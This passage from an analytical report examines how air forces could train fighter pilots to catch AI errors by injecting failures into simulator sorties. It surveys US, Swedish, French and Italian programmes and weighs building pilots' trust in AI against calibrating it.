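| 4 | Day 2 | Nothing | Learn that not every sortie has an error |
| 5 | Day 8 | Fails to report a radar hidden by terrain | Practise searching when the AI is silent |
| 6 | Day 8 | Under jamming, labels one decoy as a radar and one radar as a decoy | Learn how a condition affects the AI's reliability |
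| 7 | Day 15 | Nothing, while missiles threaten the pilot | See whether the pilot checks too much when busy |
| 8 | Day 15 | All four aircraft label a new decoy as a radar | Learn that agreement is not proof |
| 9–11 | Week 12 | Places one radar in the wrong position, in one of the three sorties | Test the pilot on an error that the course did not cover |
| Refreshers | Every few months, and after each software update | Makes errors that testers have found in the current version | Keep the practice up to date |

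In sorties 2 to 8, the AI handles 35 emitters and gets five wrong, or 14%. This is far above any acceptable rate in service, so three of the seven sorties have no errors and the instructor states the AI's true error rate. After each error, the debrief covers what caused it and what the readings showed. The instructor presents sorties 9 to 11 as ordinary tactics training so the pilot does not look for a planted mistake.

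Pilots get very little practice with each kind of error under this plan. An air force with more simulator time could repeat sorties 3 to 8 with different terrain, weather and decoys, so that pilots learn the principle behind each error instead of memorising one example. It could then use results from a whole squadron to adjust the course. If most pilots missed the error in week 12, they would need more varied practice or a shorter gap. If they caught it but opened every sensor page in sortie 7 while missiles were coming at them, the course would need fewer errors.

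## How air forces are preparing pilots to work with AI

The published work of air forces in the United States, Sweden, France and Italy includes no regular course that shows pilots AI failures in simulation. Most of this work tests the AI rather than training pilots. Officials who discuss preparing pilots mostly talk about giving them enough good experience with AI to trust it. The closest work to failure injection is a set of small French experiments.

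| Country | Tests of the AI | Preparation of pilots | Deliberate AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI flies F-16s, dodges simulated missiles and takes orders from an F-22 pilot | An experimental unit flies with CCAs | None in the published accounts |
| Sweden | AI flies a Gripen E in combat trials | None in the manufacturer's announcement | None |
| France | Pilots use an AI route planner in a simulator | Aircrew practise judging an AI's statements | Yes, but only in experiments |
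| Italy | None in the published account | A fighter school revises its syllabus every six months | None in the published account |

### The US Air Force is still learning what to teach

In June 2026 the US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build its first production Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), according to IDGA's *How CCA Will Transform Military Flight Training*. The Air Force plans to field at least 150 by 2029. Fighter pilots will direct these aircraft from their own cockpits, but the Air Force does not appear to have published a syllabus for teaching them how.

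The Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is responsible for working out how to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs). Flying's *U.S. Air Force Launches Experimental Operations Unit* reports that the unit operated as a detachment from 2023 until it became the equivalent of a squadron. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, and two other officers described its work in *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of an Air & Space Forces Association panel held in February.

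The moderator asked how the Air Force would train people to keep up as the AI changes. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, replied, "We're not there yet", and said the unit would learn what aircrew need by flying with the aircraft. He expects trust to come from repeated practice, or "sets and reps".

Jensen said someone had recently asked whether the unit needed a guidebook and a training syllabus for the tablet that controls the CCAs. The unit replied that the tablet should be as easy to use as a smartphone, which needs no manual. That is a sensible aim for the controls, but a pilot who knows how to send an aircraft to look for radars must still learn to judge whether the radar it reports is real.

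The Air Force has not assigned its first operational CCA unit to teach pilots about AI errors either. *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the planned unit at Beale Air Force Base in California would only supply aircraft for operations. The spokesperson added that the Air Force would probably not release details of its tactics for using CCAs. It could therefore be planning a course on AI errors without saying so.

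A reorganisation in 2026 may bring CCAs into fighter training sooner. In May the Air Force announced that its training units for the F-35, the F-16 and the MQ-9 drone would move to Air Combat Command, so that students encounter operational conditions earlier. Jim Sears, a retired general who helped run the command that previously had those units, told IDGA that pilots will need to learn to plan and lead missions with dozens or even hundreds of autonomous aircraft. IDGA's article covers judgement and leadership but not what pilots should do when the AI is wrong.

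### Flying with prototypes

The closest thing to published training for American CCA pilots so far comes from the Experimental Operations Unit. In April 2026, the unit finished an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California with the YFQ-44A, Anduril's prototype. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the unit's members, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled the aircraft on every sortie. The unit held another exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that summer. Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that CCAs would join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag.

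General Dale White told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that the unit's flying was "operator orientation" rather than flight test. These pilots will probably see many AI errors because the software is new, but there is no sign that anyone chooses the errors or makes sure that every pilot sees each kind.

Pilots in the experimental unit will see the prototypes fail, but pilots in ordinary squadrons need that experience most. By the time those squadrons get CCAs, engineers should have fixed the most frequent errors, so squadron pilots will have less chance of seeing the AI fail before combat. The experimental unit could help by recording the AI's errors and turning the ones that remain into simulator missions.

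Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the CCA programme, told the AFA panel that when engineers began developing the tablet, pilots wanted to see all the information and control every detail. After watching the AI perform a task hundreds of times in a virtual environment, they asked to see less and gave it broader instructions. Helfrich described this as the growth in trust the programme had expected.

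The change may have been sensible. If an AI performs a task correctly 300 times in a row, a pilot can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in those conditions. But those runs provide little evidence about conditions that the designers of the virtual environment left out, such as an enemy's new decoy. Reichenbach and colleagues' account of learned carelessness also predicts that people will want less information after a long run of successes. Helfrich's story doesn't include a case in which the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the change was sensible or careless.

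The designers should be careful about removing information that pilots no longer ask for. If the tablet stops displaying the separate sensor readings because pilots ignore them, a pilot who doubts a label will have nothing to check it against. Keeping the readings one tap away would reduce clutter and still let the pilot check the label.

### Software that could change overnight

A CCA has two layers of software. One keeps the aircraft flying safely, and the other, called mission autonomy, makes the tactical decisions a pilot would normally make. The Air Force buys them separately so it can replace the mission autonomy without redesigning the aircraft. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's mission autonomy and then switched to Anduril's during the same sortie, according to Aerospace America (2026).

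Jensen hopes that pilots will eventually be able to report a problem to the software company after a flight and fly with a corrected version the next morning. This would remove known errors quickly, which is better than training pilots to work around them. But a correction can introduce new errors that pilots have not practised handling.

Two aircraft that look the same could also run different mission autonomy software and make different mistakes. Jensen said the competing products have different strengths, which the unit plans to learn. Pilots would need to know which version they are flying with and what it does badly. A short briefing might be enough for a small update, while a new company's software could justify training on another set of simulated failures.

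Helfrich defended the Air Force's haste by saying that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. The figure refers to the system's completeness, not its accuracy, but an air force that knowingly fields unfinished software has an extra reason to teach pilots what that software can't yet do.

### Questioning an uncrewed wingman

Fighter pilots do much of their learning in the debrief after a flight. In the Mitchell Institute podcast *CCA and Pilots*, former F-15 pilot Ray O'Mara explains the usual method. Pilots first establish what happened and compare it with the plan. Where the two differ, they ask whether the change was appropriate. If it wasn't, they work out whether someone misunderstood, lacked information or had never trained for the situation.

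Jensen wants to question CCAs in the same way. In early demonstrations, software engineers had to search through code to explain what an aircraft had done, which was too slow for a pilots' debrief. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is therefore building an AI assistant, the Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine (ARCADE), for the Experimental Operations Unit. The laboratory delivered a prototype for testing in early July.

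ARCADE takes in the mission plan and the flight data, and pilots ask it questions. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, says the aim is to let pilots ask about the data as if the AI that flew the CCA were in the room. Pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but a debrief may involve dozens of questions, so ARCADE should save time.

ARCADE could make real failures much more useful for training. If it can establish that a CCA mislabelled a decoy because only one aircraft had a clear view, the pilot can learn from an error that happened on an ordinary training flight, even though no instructor planted it or knew its cause beforehand.

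But ARCADE could also give a convincing but false explanation. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that it faces the same risk of hallucination as other language models, and that commercial models don't use the language of Air Force pilots. If ARCADE attributes an error to the viewing angle when the real cause was jamming, the pilot will become suspicious of the wrong labels. The pilot may also feel more confident because the error seems to have been explained.

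The quality of the explanation depends partly on what the CCA records. Helfrich said engineers were still learning which commands and which parts of the software's logic they could extract for a debrief. ARCADE can report why the software chose a label if the record includes the reason. If the record covers only what the aircraft did, ARCADE has to infer the reason from that behaviour. Pilots should be able to see whether the reason they are given was recorded or inferred.

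ARCADE is therefore another AI assistant that pilots could rely on too much. The simulator is a good place to test it. An instructor could inject an error with a known cause, have trainees use ARCADE to investigate, and compare its explanation with the actual cause. Trainees would also practice checking its answers against the flight data.

The tool also depends on someone asking the right question. A pilot who attacks a decoy and never learns it was one has no reason to ask why the CCA labeled it a radar. On training ranges, where instructors know what every emitter is, ARCADE could avoid this problem by listing each wrong label at the start of the debrief.

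### Pilots who watched the AI evade missiles

The US Air Force's most publicised work with AI and pilots is a series of flight tests. In one of them, Have Remy, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School were aboard a jet while an AI dodged simulated missiles. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works ran the project with the school. It sees such exercises as a way to make people comfortable with AI, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

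According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin built dozens of AI agents for the project and trained them in simplified simulations, varying the conditions at random so that the agents would learn to adapt. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulations. In the last of these, students sat in the simulator's cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air.

The students then flew at least five agents on about six flights in the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. They took back control when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the agent exceeded a safety limit.

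The AI agents sometimes flew in surprising ways. One turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The crew floated out of their seats as the aircraft went through a wide outside turn and into a dive. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said agents sometimes did things that pilots would not recognise as missile evasion.

This sequence of watching the AI in a simulator and then flying with it would suit a training course. But the project measured whether skills learned in simulation carried over to a real aircraft, not whether students could tell when the agent was making a mistake. The missile was unavoidable in some scenarios, so a hit didn't prove that the agent had flown badly.

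Instructors can find it hard to judge whether an unusual manoeuvre, such as the strange turn, is a mistake or a better tactic than the pilot's own. They can be certain that a label was wrong, because an emitter is either a radar or a decoy. If they treat every unfamiliar move as an error, they will teach pilots to under-rely on the AI. They could begin with moves that are clearly wrong, such as turning towards a missile site that the AI has failed to detect, and leave the doubtful ones for discussion.

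### A fighter syllabus for AI agents

At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, DARPA and the Air Force are training AI agents in F-16s that keep the sensors and communications of ordinary fighters. The programme, called AI Reinforcements (AIR), made its first autonomous flight in July 2026. According to a second article in Aerospace America, the planned training resembles a human pilot's. The agents would start with dogfighting, move on to single opponents at longer distances, then fly in pairs and finally in groups of four. However, Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the first sorties introduced them to tactical intercepts.

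Brigadier General James Valpiani, who manages the programme, said the flights would show how well the agents cope with the uncertainty, deception and damaged systems that human pilots face. These are the conditions in which a CCA pilot most needs to know what the AI will do. The best agents are due to move to the CCA programme, so simulator training could use the errors they make at Eglin as realistic examples.

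According to the U.S. Air Force, human pilots sit in these F-16s to monitor the AI. They need to notice when an agent is going wrong and take over in time, and failure injection would teach similar skills. But they are test pilots whose job on those flights is to watch for trouble, whereas a squadron pilot with four CCAs will have to notice errors while flying a fighter and planning an attack.

Other American tests have examined whether pilots can direct AI aircraft or use AI advice at all. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in the air in October 2026. The pilot gave tactical commands during simulated combat, and the AI turned each one into tasks and manoeuvres, according to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*. The test was a milestone for the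 CCA programme, but neither account describes what the pilot would have done if the AI had misinterpreted a command.

In a test at Eglin, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s, smaller uncrewed aircraft that stand in for CCAs, against two opponents. The main aim was to study the pilots' workload and grasp of the situation. The test also produced recommendations on how to show pilots the AI's planned actions, which could make errors easier to notice before they cause harm.

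At the conference where a test pilot described that flight, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger said that AI can identify threats and recommend attacks, but that operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the use of weapons. This safeguard depends on the pilot's ability to reject a wrong label. In the experiments on automation bias, people often approved wrong recommendations even when they had the evidence to reject them. Testing that ability would therefore be part of testing the safeguard, as well as part of pilot training.

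In two other tests, the AI worked with live data. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes 27 intercepts that AI agents flew in the X-62A over eight flights, using a real infrared sensor. In August 2025, American fighter pilots got advice about their routes and nearby enemy aircraft from an AI "air battle manager", a job that people on the ground usually do. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) notes that decisions took seconds rather than minutes. That speed leaves pilots less time to question the advice.

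### The aircraft failed, but the AI didn't

One American experiment came close to failure injection. Stanford University and the Test Pilot School tested an AI assistant that searches manuals and checklists when something goes wrong in flight. *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Stanford Report, 2026) says that 24 of the school's pilots flew a Learjet through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose puzzling faults.

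The faults were in the aircraft, and the article doesn't mention any deliberate errors in the assistant's advice. The researchers had worked hard to stop the assistant making things up, which makes sense for a first test of whether the tool is useful. A similar experiment in the team's simulator could have the assistant recommend the wrong checklist for one of the faults, to test whether pilots who had come to depend on the tool noticed the mistake.

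Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights had shown what information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure. Those follow-up questions could help measure reliance by showing whether pilots check where the assistant's recommendation came from or only ask for the next step. The researchers were still analysing the results when the article appeared in January 2026.

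### Sweden, France and Italy

Sweden's best-known work in this area is on the AI itself. In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that the manufacturer Saab's own AI agents had controlled a Gripen E fighter in flight, in scenarios against opponents too distant to see. Saab develops the agents in what it calls its AI Fighter Pilot Academy, which trains only software and gives the agents millions of simulated flight hours.

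Saab says the agents could either support a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft. The two roles would require different training, because a pilot who receives tactical advice has to decide whether to follow it, while a pilot who directs another aircraft may have to notice a mistake it is already making. Saab's announcement does not discuss how pilots would prepare for either role.

French Air Force researchers have studied how pilots respond to the limits of a cockpit AI. In *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues (2022) put four experienced pilots in a Mirage 2000 simulator. They had to cross hostile territory below 10,000 feet, bomb a target on time and return undetected by enemy radar. An AI called PathOptim calculated routes around missile sites. Green routes were the safest, red the fastest and amber a compromise.

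New missile sites appeared during the flight, and the pilots had to update PathOptim and follow a new route. The researchers also added soldiers with rocket launchers, a threat that PathOptim could not take into account. The researchers had told the pilots about PathOptim's limits beforehand, so adding the soldiers tested whether the pilots remembered them.

Donnot and colleagues judged trust from what the pilots did, so they were measuring reliance. They considered trust appropriate if a pilot updated the AI and followed its route when it could help. Ignoring a useful route counted as too little trust, while failing to update an old route, or asking for a new one when the AI could not help, counted as too much.

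All four pilots bombed the target and survived. They followed the AI's routes for 62% to 73% of the flight and showed appropriate trust in 33% to 82% of events. The paper doesn't report whether they trusted the AI too much or too little in the remaining events, or how they responded to the soldiers, so it can't show whether knowing about the blind spot protected them.

Pilots with more events tended to show appropriate trust more often. They may have learned to use PathOptim as they went along, but the way events were counted could also explain the pattern. The researchers counted an additional event each extra time a pilot chose to use PathOptim, and these events mostly counted as appropriate trust. A pilot who liked the AI could therefore have more events and a higher rate of appropriate trust without learning anything. With four pilots, the pattern could also be due to chance.

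The researchers aimed to improve the AI, not to train pilots. For example, they recommended that it tell pilots how far they can safely stray from a route. But their method would work well in a training course. An instructor could include a threat that the AI can't detect, record how the pilot responds, and replay the mission afterwards with the pilot's eye movements shown.

France has also come closest to training pilots on AI errors, with a short experimental drill that Hurault and colleagues gave to aircrew. The drill shows that fighter crews can practise with a faulty AI without a full simulator or much of their time.

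*Redefining How We Train Modern Fighter Pilots* (Laird, 2025) describes actual fighter training at Italy's International Flight Training School, which Laird visited. The Italian Air Force runs the school with the manufacturer Leonardo and with CAE, the company that employs Scielzo and Lin. Every six months, the school's instructors meet instructors from F-35 and Eurofighter squadrons to update the syllabus. New information about an enemy radar can reach the simulators within weeks.

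Laird doesn't mention training on AI errors, but the school has much of the equipment it would need. Students fly real jets while instructors on the ground send simulated fighters and missile sites to their cockpit displays. Instructors could probably use the same system to mislabel a missile site on purpose. Students would have to catch the error while coping with the physical strain of real flight.

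The school's way of updating its syllabus would also suit software that changes often. Six months is too long to wait if a new version of an AI starts making a dangerous mistake, but a few weeks might be acceptable. Squadrons could report AI errors to the school the way they now report what they learn about enemy aircraft.

Laird also gives an example of early training that taught the wrong habits. The US Air Force's old T-38 trainer was so difficult to land that one instructor spent about a quarter of the syllabus on landing. Pilots then arrived at F-35 squadrons with habits that instructors had to break. Students who spend their first years with a simulated AI that never fails could develop a habit of accepting its labels, which could be just as hard to break.

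### Building trust or calibrating it

Building pilots' trust in an AI means getting them to rely on it more, while calibrating that trust may mean getting them to rely on it less. The same training serves both goals when pilots trust a good AI too little. Once they trust it enough, the goals conflict, because more good experience with the AI will make them check it less.

The case for building trust first is that a pilot who rejects the AI gets no benefit from it. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, made this argument in a report summarised in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022). She wrote that CCAs will be effective mainly if they work well with people, and warned that pilots might not trust the aircraft unless the Air Force prepared for this early. Because one error can undo the effect of many successes, showing new pilots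 a failure too soon might put them off using the AI.

Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, made a similar case for simulations and exercises in July 2026, saying, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This is compatible with showing pilots AI failures. A simulation provides that basis only if the AI sometimes fails in it, because a pilot who has seen the AI fail has a better basis for deciding when to trust it.

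Some calls for trust in AI apply less well to pilots than they first appear to. In September 2026, *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reported remarks about building trust in AI that Michael Hiatt, an executive at Epirus, made at an Air Force conference. Hiatt was talking about weapons that shoot down drones from the ground, where crews may have only seconds to act. He and Lockheed Martin's managers also work for companies that sell these systems and benefit if the armed forces trust them.

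People in the industry also talk about calibrated trust, which Mike Benitez of Shield AI called "justified confidence" on the Mitchell Institute podcast. He compared AI to a radar. Before using a radar, pilots learn its theory, its expected range and the symbols that show when it is working poorly. A similar description of an AI's limits would give instructors a list of failures for pilots to practise handling.

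An example shows when building trust is enough. Suppose a pilot working alone classifies 80% of emitters correctly in normal conditions and 70% under jamming, while the AI classifies 90% correctly in normal conditions and 60% under jamming.

| What the pilot does | Correct if jamming affects 20% of emitters | Correct if jamming affects 60% of emitters |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 78% | 74% |
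| Always follows the AI | 84% | 72% |
| Follows the AI except under jamming | 86% | 78% |

When there is little jamming, persuading a sceptical pilot to follow the AI improves results by six percentage points, and teaching the pilot when to ignore it adds only two more. When jamming is heavy, a pilot who always follows the AI does worse than one who never uses it. An air force that judged its training by peacetime results would therefore see most of the benefits of trusting the AI and little of the harm.

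Repeated practice also provides better evidence about some kinds of behaviour than others. Jensen gave the example of an attack with 150 aircraft, in which every crew has to trust the CCAs to stay in their assigned airspace. Pilots can see whether a CCA does this, so many successful flights are a good reason to trust it to do so again. But they often can't see whether it has labelled a decoy correctly, so many flights without an obvious problem are a much weaker reason to trust its labels, unless someone tells the pilots afterwards which ones were wrong.

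The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether pilots would give up on an AI after seeing it fail in training. The evidence so far suggests that most would not. Helfrich's pilots quickly became willing to delegate, and the Berlin students who saw an early failure regained trust in their aid but kept checking it. However, pilots who volunteer to work with new AI are probably more enthusiastic than the average pilot, and the students had to use their aid.

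An air force could do both by starting with a few sorties in which the AI works well, but it is unclear how soon to introduce failures. The Experimental Operations Unit could find out by giving two groups of pilots the same simulated errors, one group in the first week of a course and the other in the last. Some months later, it would give both groups an unfamiliar error and compare how many pilots in each group caught it and how often each group rejected the AI when it was right.
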